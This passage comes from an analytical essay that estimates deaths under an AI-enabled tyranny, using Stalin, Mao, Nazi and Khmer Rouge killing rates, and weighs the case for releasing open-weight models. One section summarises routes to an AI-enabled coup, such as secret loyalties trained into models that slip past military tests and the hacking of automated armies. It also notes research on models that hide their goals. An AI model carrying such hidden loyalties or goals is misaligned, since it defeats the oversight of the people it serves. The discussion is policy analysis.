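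Mao's death in 1976 had less effect on the death toll, since the famine and the worst killings of the Cultural Revolution were already over. But it allowed Deng Xiaoping to abandon the collective farming that had made the famine possible.

Foreign armies stopped the killing only where the killers had also attacked other countries. Vietnam invaded Cambodia after repeated Khmer Rouge raids across its border, and the Allies did not fight Germany mainly to save its victims. Nobody invaded the Soviet Union or China to stop Stalin or Mao. Nuclear weapons have since made such a rescue even less likely, as no country has ever conquered a state with them.

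### Rivals and successors

AI could make outside intervention harder still. 80,000 Hours argues that a state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them, or get its way just by threatening to. It points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American precision weapons and computing power proved overwhelming. Amodei thinks such a lead could grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

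A balance of power between states would not necessarily protect their citizens. Amodei notes that several countries could have powerful AI and deter one another while each repressed its own people, who would have no comparable AI. The history of technology in war gives these arguments some support, but claims about how large or lasting an advantage AI would bring rest on reasoning alone.

Dictators have tried to avoid the problem of succession by prolonging their lives. Kim Il-Sung, who founded North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people, but he died in 1994. 80,000 Hours suggests that a future dictator could instead leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with error-correcting techniques to keep its goals from changing. If AI had also replaced the senior officials, there would be no frightened colleagues to end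 the terror after the dictator's death, as Stalin's did in 1953.

But succession is an unreliable protection. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without giving up its system of rule, and hundreds of thousands of people died in a famine soon after the first handover. Stalin was a successor, and he killed far more people than Lenin had. A mild dictator who ruled for ever would keep out a future Stalin as well as a future reformer. This is only partly reassuring, because the people most determined to entrench themselves may not be mild.

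### Soldiers who refuse

Amodei argues that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be as long as they need people to carry out their orders, because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". The best evidence for this comes from confrontations between soldiers and crowds. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup in Moscow collapsed. But when the general commanding China's 38th Army refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the authorities imprisoned him and other officers carried out the order.

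Refusal did much less to protect the victims of the four deadliest regimes. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów, in Poland, in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted, and at least 80 per cent of those told to shoot kept shooting until the end. Himmler worried about his gunmen, so he looked for another way to kill, and many of Stalin's regional police chiefs asked to shoot more people than Moscow had ordered.

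AI would therefore remove a limit that was already weak when a government had taught its agents to despise or fear the victims. Removing it would probably matter more if a ruler wanted to attack citizens whom soldiers saw as people like themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a completely loyal automated army and police force that would follow a dictator's orders and put down uprisings. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that one person, or a handful, could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

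The same weapons could also bring a dictator to power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes several routes. A head of state could insist that military AI obey presidential orders even when they are illegal. The head of an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty that the army's tests fail to detect. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could hack an automated army or quietly build their own. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Once in power, the new ruler could use AI workers to defeat strikes and to replace even close allies. Forethought warns that this could lead to atrocities.

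These routes are scenarios that all assume AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought considered such deception still basic and easy to discover.

Forethought also proposes safeguards that would make a ruler depend on other people again. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, or several people could have to approve any large operation. Autonomous weapons could have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement, and a rule against firing on the country's own citizens. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards while seizing power, so they would have to be in place early and hard for one person to undo.

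An international ban on autonomous weapons is not close. A United Nations conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The delegates agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status.

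### AI systems that refuse

Automating an army need not make it obedient if developers build AI that refuses some orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Refusal by AI could be more effective than refusal by soldiers. When one of the policemen at Józefów dropped out, another could take his place, but thousands of copies of the same model might all refuse together. Because they are copies, they might also all obey if someone trained the refusal out of them.

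Tests of current models give mixed evidence. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues in which eight models received 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent. The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, because they may not hold up against people trying to get round them, or when a model works largely on its own.

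In *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military scenarios, four leading models refused only 4 to 18 per cent of the time. These results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier experiment, in which models were asked outright for illegal acts. More worryingly, *WARBENCH* found no connection between how often a model refused and how well it followed the laws of war when it did answer. None of the models refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence in them was similar to that in the others.

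Refusal by AI models can also help a tyranny. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models from seven families declined 75 per cent of requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. A model like this might refuse to help a family escape from a district that the government had sealed off.

The greater difficulty is that whoever trains a model decides what it refuses. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks obscuring who holds the power to shape AI behaviour. A dictator who took over a developer, or retrained an open-weight model, could leave the refusals out. AI that refuses therefore protects better against someone trying to take power than against a ruler who already controls the training.

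### Rulers who do not need workers

Governments have sometimes kept people alive for their labour. About two million captured Soviet soldiers had died in German hands by early 1942. The death rate then fell as Germany ran short of workers and put more of the survivors to work. But the Germans shot 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in the Lublin district in November 1943 despite a severe labour shortage, so being useful did little to protect a group the regime had decided to destroy.

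*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner 2015) provides more systematic evidence. Its model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarized, institutions constrain how groups share that money, and labour is unproductive. A government that lives off its people's work loses income by killing them, but if it lives off oil, killing a rival group leaves more oil money for everyone else. Data on countries and ethnic groups confirm that oil, gas and diamonds make mass killing more likely.

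AI could make human labour much less valuable while giving whoever controls it an income that needs few workers. In this model, both changes would raise the risk. Nobody has been able to test whether income from AI would affect rulers in the same way as income from oil.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, uses the same analogy to predict neglect rather than massacre. Citizens have bargaining power because their leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Rulers who get their revenue from AI would lose this reason to pay for schools, hospitals and welfare. The essays compare two dictatorships that each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept most of the money, the rate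 fell only from 263 to 109. Neglect on that scale can kill as many people as a massacre, and some of the deaths might count as democide under Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life.

The comparison also shows that a ruler who does not depend on taxes can still look after people. The Intelligence Curse cites research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt led autocrats such as Oman's to build welfare states. It argues that this would probably not happen in a dictatorship with advanced AI, because the regime could spot most threats early and use drones against the rest.

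### A ruler nobody can threaten

A dictator who fears nobody does not need to kill to stay safe. In Gregory, Schröder and Sonin's model of repression, a ruler who can tolerate enough enemies removes nobody. Stalin launched the Great Terror because he expected a war and feared disloyalty, and Mao began the Cultural Revolution to defeat opponents in his own party. If AI had made them invulnerable, they might have spared many of those victims.

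But fear of enemies at home probably explains only a minority of the deaths. The middle counts for Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge, which leave out most of the famine deaths, add up to roughly 9 to 16 million. Even if fear lay behind all of those deaths, it would account for little more than a quarter of the 58 million.

Most of the other deaths had causes that might not recur under AI, which is a different reason for optimism. About 47 million people died in the Soviet and Chinese famines or were killed by Hitler's government, which did nearly all its killing during a war of conquest. A state with automated farms would not need to take grain from hungry peasants, and a state that already dominated the world would have no wars of conquest to fight.

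Keeping people alive could also become very cheap relative to the size of the economy. Amodei suggests AI might make annual economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent possible. An economy growing at 10 per cent a year becomes about eight times as large in 22 years. If feeding everybody took 5 per cent of output at the start, and the cost of the food stayed the same, it would take 0.6 per cent by the end.

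Cheap food doesn't help people whose ruler won't feed them. Stalin's government kept grain in reserve while peasants starved, and Equatorial Guinea could have afforded far better health care. Caplan also points out that Communist rule was most secure during the famines, which counts against the idea that security makes a ruler harmless.

A dictator with an AI army might still feel insecure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that enemies or insiders could take over military AI through hacking, political subversion or hidden instructions. A dictator who feared hidden instructions might purge engineers as Stalin purged army officers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they govern by threatening punishment, which does not work on AI, and because automation would leave them with more and more redundant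 and disaffected citizens. If so, rulers would still have enemies to fear, and they would need those citizens less.

Becoming secure could also be deadly. A state might have to fight a major war to eliminate its rivals, and Hitler's conquests put millions more people within his reach. Even a bloodless victory would leave the winner in control of many people it had never regarded as its own. No ruler has ever been as secure as the one in this argument, so there is only indirect historical evidence that such a ruler would kill less.

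### What the ruler wants

Very different dictators behave alike when they are afraid, since almost any of them might order troops to shoot if a revolt seemed about to succeed. A ruler with nothing to fear is freer to act on other wishes. If killing also no longer deprived the ruler of workers, soldiers or foreign support, the number of deaths would depend mainly on those wishes. Someone who wanted only luxury and admiration would have little reason to harm anyone, although people might still die of neglect.

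A fanatic would be far more dangerous than a ruler who kills only to stay in power. The Nazis did not need to kill Jewish children or disabled patients to keep power, and their plans for the Soviet Union included many more deaths after victory. This is the best historical evidence that being secure in power would not stop every ruler from killing. Defeat was the most important limit on how many people the Nazis killed, and AI might remove that limit for a similar regime.

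A fanatic could cause a disaster without wanting anyone dead. Mao wanted China to become rich, and he changed course only after millions had starved. A fanatic whose power and income came from AI could persist with a failing plan for longer, because the failure would do less damage to the government. An AI system left to carry out the plan after the ruler died might never abandon it.

It is hard to say how likely such a ruler would be. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, rather than revolutionaries, best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup. Many of them may have no ideology that calls for mass killing. But someone who seized power with AI would not first have to win over followers, as a revolutionary does, so a fanatic whose ideas had never attracted anyone else could succeed.

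## Estimating the death toll of an entrenched AI-enabled tyranny

The number of people an entrenched tyranny would kill depends on how many it ruled, how fast it killed them and for how long. Multiplying these by the chance that the tyranny arises gives the expected number of deaths:

*D* = *P* × *N* × *r* × *Y*.

*P* is the probability of the tyranny and *N* is the number of people it rules. The killing rate, *r*, is the share of those people the regime kills in an average year. *Y* is the number of years the killing lasts, which may be far less than the life of the regime. Historical evidence is some help in estimating *r*, less in estimating *Y* and almost none in estimating *P*.

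### Killing rates under the four regimes

A regime's killing rate is the number of deaths divided by the person-years lived under it (one person ruled for one year is one person-year). Stalin ruled for about 24 years over a population that averaged roughly 170 million, which makes about 4.1 billion person-years. The broad count of nine million deaths therefore gives a rate of 0.22 per cent, or about one person in 450, each year.

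| Regime | Person-years | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 24 years × 170 million = 4.1 billion | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.22% |
| China under Mao | 27 years × 700 million = 18.9 billion | 0.01–0.03% | 0.02–0.05% | 0.19% |
| Nazi Germany and occupied Europe, 1939–45 | 5.7 years × 200 million = 1.1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 3.7 years × 7.2 million = 27 million | 4% | 6% | 7% |

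The German row is the roughest, because the number of people under German control changed as the front moved, and 200 million is only a guess at the average. The Cambodian rate allows for the fall in population during Khmer Rouge rule and would otherwise be 6.4 per cent. Zhemkova estimates that the Soviet authorities shot 1.0 to 1.1 million people on political charges, which fits a narrow rate of 0.02 to 0.03 per cent for Stalin.

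Rummel also published annual rates of 0.42 per cent for the Soviet Union, 0.12 per cent for Communist China, 0.09 per cent for Germany and 8.16 per cent for Khmer Rouge Cambodia. These rates are hard to compare. The Soviet rate averages Stalin's years with the much less deadly decades up to 1987, but uses a death toll that is far too high. The Chinese rate leaves out the famine. The German rate covers only the regime's own citizens, so it leaves out almost everyone the Nazis killed.

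The rate of killing fell almost to zero in the Soviet Union after Stalin died and in China after Mao died. Suppose the Soviet government killed 100,000 of its own people between 1953 and 1991, a deliberately high guess. In a population of about 240 million, that is 0.001 per cent a year. Ten thousand killings a year in China since Mao's death would be a similar rate. Including these later years lowers the average Soviet broad rate to 0.07 per cent a year for 1929 to 1991, and the average rate for Communist China to about 0.04 per cent a year for 1949 to 2025.

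### One large country and the whole world

A tyranny that killed 0.2 per cent of its population a year, roughly the broad rate for both Stalin and Mao, would kill about 16 million people a year if it ruled the world's 8.2 billion. That would add about a quarter to the roughly 60 million deaths that already occur each year. If it ruled 1.4 billion people, about the population of India or China, it would kill 2.8 million a year.

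Tyranny in one country deserves at least as much attention as a tyrannical world government. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a tyrant who takes over one great power and stays there. The country need not already be a dictatorship. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for most of the fall.

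The next table applies the 0.2 per cent rate over different lengths of time, assuming that births keep the population steady. Five years represents a regime that kills only while it seizes and secures power. Twenty-five years is about as long as Stalin or Mao ruled, and a century represents a regime that does not stop killing.

| How long the killing lasts | Share of the population killed | Deaths in a country of 1.4 billion | Deaths worldwide |
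|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 14 million | 82 million |
| 25 years | 5% | 70 million | 410 million |
| 100 years | 20% | 280 million | 1.6 billion |

If the killing never stopped, each century would add another 1.6 billion deaths worldwide, and the toll would have no upper limit. Caplan's 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years would then imply 820 million expected deaths. If the same government killed only in its first five years, the expected toll would be 4.1 million. The two calculations differ only in *Y*, the number of years of killing, which accounts for the whole two-hundredfold difference.

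No government on record has killed 0.2 per cent of its population a year for a century. The closest case to steady killing by a long-lived regime is North Korea, to which Rummel gives a rate of 0.25 per cent over the 39 years to 1987, but he listed it only as "suspected" because he had too few good estimates. A gradual decline seems more plausible than a constant rate, and would make the toll much lower. If the rate started at 0.2 per cent and halved every ten years, a world tyranny that lasted for ever would kill about 240 million people, most of them in the first two decades. The best evidence that rates fall is that killing declined after Stalin and Mao died. The main reason to expect worse is that AI might keep a ruler's policies in force after the ruler's death.

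The Cambodian rate could not last either, because killing 7 per cent of people every year would halve a population in about ten years. But the Khmer Rouge killed more than a fifth of the country in less than four years, and the same share of today's world population would be nearly two billion people.

### Comparison with pandemics

| Pandemic kills | Deaths | Equivalent time under a world tyranny | Equivalent time under a tyranny over 1.4 billion |
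|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of humanity | 8.2 million | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1% of humanity | 82 million | 5 years | 29 years |
| 15% of humanity | 1.2 billion | 75 years | 440 years |

COVID-19 killed 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the world's people, as many as a world tyranny would kill in one or two years at Stalin's rate. An attack that killed 15 per cent of the world's people, Bostrom's threshold, would kill more than a tyranny that ruled the whole world for a lifetime, and about seventeen times as many as the same tyranny ruling one country of 1.4 billion for a lifetime. A tyranny over a single country would therefore have to last for centuries, or kill much faster than Stalin did, to match the worst pandemics that people worry about, though it could easily match one on the scale of those in living memory.

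### Dictatorships that killed few people

The 0.2 per cent rate comes from two of the deadliest governments on record, and nobody knows whether an AI-enabled tyranny would resemble them.

Rummel lists the fifteen states that killed the largest share of their own citizens per year, and fourteen of them killed at least 0.2 per cent. Adding Nazi Germany, most of whose victims were foreigners, and Mao's China, if its famine deaths are counted, makes sixteen, or just under 4 per cent of the 432 regimes he identified. Those 432 include democracies, so the share among dictatorships must be higher, but it is still small.

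His averages, by contrast, put the typical authoritarian regime at 0.21 per cent a year and the typical totalitarian one at 0.40 per cent, which suggests that an ordinary dictator killed at about Stalin's rate. But these averages give a country of three million people as much weight as China, and small countries tend to have the extreme rates. Fourteen of the fifteen states on his list had fewer than 25 million people. The statistical tests in Rummel's *Statistics of Democide* (1997) are skewed in the same direction. Their sample of 214 regimes includes all 141 that committed democide but only 73 of the 291 that did not, so regimes that committed democide make up two-thirds of the sample but only a third of the full list.

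Weighting by population avoids the problem of small countries. Rummel's study covers 88 years, and he takes 2.3 billion as a typical world population for the period, which gives about 205 billion person-years. If two-thirds of those were lived under dictatorships of some kind, the 58 million deaths in the broad count would alone come to 0.04 per cent a year across all dictatorships. Adding Rummel's figures for the other dictatorships, which are probably too high, raises the rate to about 0.09 per cent. So including every dictatorship cuts the rate by between half and four-fifths. It doesn't fall further because China and the Soviet Union, two of the deadliest states, also had two of the largest populations.

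Present-day autocracies kill at a much lower rate. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies, with six billion inhabitants. At Stalin's rate of 0.2 per cent a year, they would kill 12 million people annually. Uppsala estimates that 245,000 people died in armed conflicts in 2025. Even if autocracies had killed all of them, their rate would be 0.004 per cent, a fiftieth of Stalin's. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it leaves out executions, deaths in prison and famine, and because the report's autocracies include India, which still holds contested elections. Dividing the same deaths by the 2.3 billion people in what the report calls closed autocracies gives 0.01 per cent.

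If nothing else is known about a tyrant, 0.05 per cent a year is therefore a fairer starting point than 0.2 per cent. Using the lower rate reduces every toll in the scenarios by three-quarters. A world tyranny that killed at this rate for 25 years would cause about 100 million deaths. The higher rate is a better guide if the ruler plans to remake society.

### Bursts of killing

Multiplying a rate by a number of years assumes that killing is steady, which it has seldom been. Rummel's *Democide Through the Years* plots the number of people killed each year against the number living under totalitarian rule. The two rose together until the Second World War. Then the totalitarian population grew much larger and stayed near its peak for about thirty years, while the killing declined. The correlation over the whole period was only 0.25, so the number of people under totalitarian rule is a poor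 guide to how many are killed in a given year.

Rummel explains that totalitarians killed most when they took power and began tearing down the old society. After some years the original revolutionaries died or lost out to less fanatical successors, who gave up the unworkable plans. The real pattern was probably even more uneven than his graph shows, because he spread a regime's killings evenly over its lifetime when he could not date them.

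However, the worst burst of killing sometimes came years after a regime took power. The Great Leap Forward began nine years into Mao's rule, and the Great Terror came almost a decade into Stalin's. Five years of mild rule would therefore not show that a regime was safe.

The five-year scenario also looks too mild because killing comes in bursts. The Chinese famine killed about 30 million of some 660 million people in four years, or 1.1 per cent a year. The Soviet famine killed at about 1 per cent a year. Outside the famine years, the broad rate for Mao's China was only about 0.03 per cent. A world tyranny that killed at 1 per cent a year for its first four years and then stopped would cause about 330 million deaths, not much fewer than the 410 million for a whole lifetime at 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the deaths in a reign can happen in one short period, so even a short-lived tyranny could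 cause mass casualties.

### Famine and the worst case

Without the famine deaths, Stalin's broad rate falls to 0.10 per cent and Mao's to at most 0.05 per cent. The toll of a world tyranny over 25 years then falls from 410 million to between 40 and 200 million. On the narrow count, it would be 20 to 60 million. These lower figures are appropriate if one thinks automated farming would prevent another Great Leap Forward, but not if one expects the ruler to neglect people whose labour is no longer useful, because neglect can kill in the same way as famine.

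The four regimes also cannot show how bad the worst tyranny would be. If the next regime came from the same pool as Rummel's 432, it would have a 1 in 433 chance of a higher killing rate than all of them. That figure would not apply to a ruler with an automated army and no rivals, whose regime would not resemble past ones.

A country's size might protect its people to some extent, because a disaster that would strike all of a small country usually strikes only parts of a large one. In Sichuan, the recorded death rate in 1960 was more than four percentage points above normal, not far from Cambodian levels, while the rate for China as a whole was far lower. But under a world tyranny with one plan and one food system, disaster could strike everywhere at once.

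At most, a world tyranny could kill all 8.2 billion people alive. Even a 1 per cent chance of this would add 82 million deaths to its expected toll, as many as five years of killing at Stalin's rate. Nobody can derive this probability from the historical record, but it could add more to the expected toll than everything the record covers.

### An attack that leads to tyranny

Treating a mass-casualty attack and a tyranny as separate risks ignores the possibility that one leads to the other. In *20th Century Democide*, Rummel writes that absolute power "simply waits for an excuse", such as an assassination, an attempted coup or a natural disaster, and that most democides take place under cover of war or revolution, or just afterwards. An engineered pandemic would be a strong excuse because it would give a government reasons to restrict movement, read private messages and search laboratories,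 and frightened people might welcome all three.

The excuse need not be deadly, though. The Reichstag fire of 1933 killed nobody, and Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the next day. COVID-19 produced no new totalitarian states. A government's existing aims seem to matter more than the number of dead, although no modern country has been through a pandemic that killed 15 per cent of its people.

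The link changes the terms on which oversight is worthwhile. If an attack that kills *A* people would lead, with probability *p*, to a tyranny that kills *T*, then preventing it saves *A* lives directly and another *p* × *T* on average. Oversight that makes the attack less likely by *a* and the tyranny more likely by *t* therefore reduces expected deaths when

*t* / *a* < *A* / *T* + *p*.

Without the link, *p* is zero and only the ratio of the two death tolls matters. The table shows that ratio for a world tyranny that kills 0.2 per cent of the population a year. Each entry is how many percentage points oversight could add to the risk of tyranny, for each point it takes off the risk of an attack, before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

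| Attack kills | Killing lasts 5 years | 25 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of humanity | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1% of humanity | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 15% of humanity | 15 | 3 | 0.75 |

If one attack in ten led to tyranny, every entry would rise by 0.1 points. This would make little difference for the worst pandemics, but it would greatly strengthen the case for preventing small attacks. For an attack that kills 0.1 per cent of humanity and a tyranny that kills for 25 years, the acceptable increase would rise from 0.02 to 0.12 points, because most of the expected deaths would come from the tyranny that followed.

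Causation can also run the other way, because opponents with no hope of winning by ordinary means might use a pathogen, or one might escape from the tyrant's own weapons programme. A tyrant might also capture the oversight, but *t*, the hardest quantity in the inequality to estimate, already includes that danger.

### What this implies for open weights

The death tolls measure how severe the two outcomes would be, but not how likely each one is. A decision about open weights requires both, along with an estimate of how much a release would change each probability.

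*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that biological attacks made possible by open models would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, or ten million over a century. If a world tyranny would kill 410 million people, openness would have to lower the chance of one by about 2.4 percentage points over the century to save as many lives as the attacks would take.

80,000 Hours puts the total risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at only 0.3 per cent. On that estimate, openness could not save enough lives by preventing tyranny, even if it removed the risk completely. This holds even if a world tyranny killed for a full century, since 0.3 per cent of 1.6 billion deaths is about five million. If the risk were 10 per cent, openness would save enough lives by removing a quarter of it. The argument from lives saved works only for people who think a world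 tyranny is much likelier than 80,000 Hours does, who expect it to kill far more people, or who think 100,000 deaths a year is too high. Advocates of open models can still appeal to freedom or to the other benefits of release.

Amodei writes that we should probably worry substantially more about people using AI to seize or hold power than about small groups using it for destruction, but he gives no probabilities. He favors denying advanced chips to autocracies, strengthening democracies and watching AI companies closely.

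It is also uncertain whether open models would make tyranny less likely. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter drones, cyberattacks and propaganda run by powerful AI, and a released model would put that within reach of more governments and companies. But a dictator can download the model too. 80,000 Hours points out that a government wanting to entrench itself could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. Open weights would make the technology easier to obtain.

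The usefulness of open weights also depends on computing power. A government with a large data centre could run millions of copies of an open model to read messages and track opponents, while a dissident with a laptop could run only one small model, slowly. Amodei worries that governments with large data centres but no leading AI developers could seize the centres and the AI running in them. If the best models were open, those governments would need only the machines. Open weights would therefore restrain a tyrant most where rival states, companies or regional governments had a lot of computing power themselves, and least where the ruler controlled nearly all of it.
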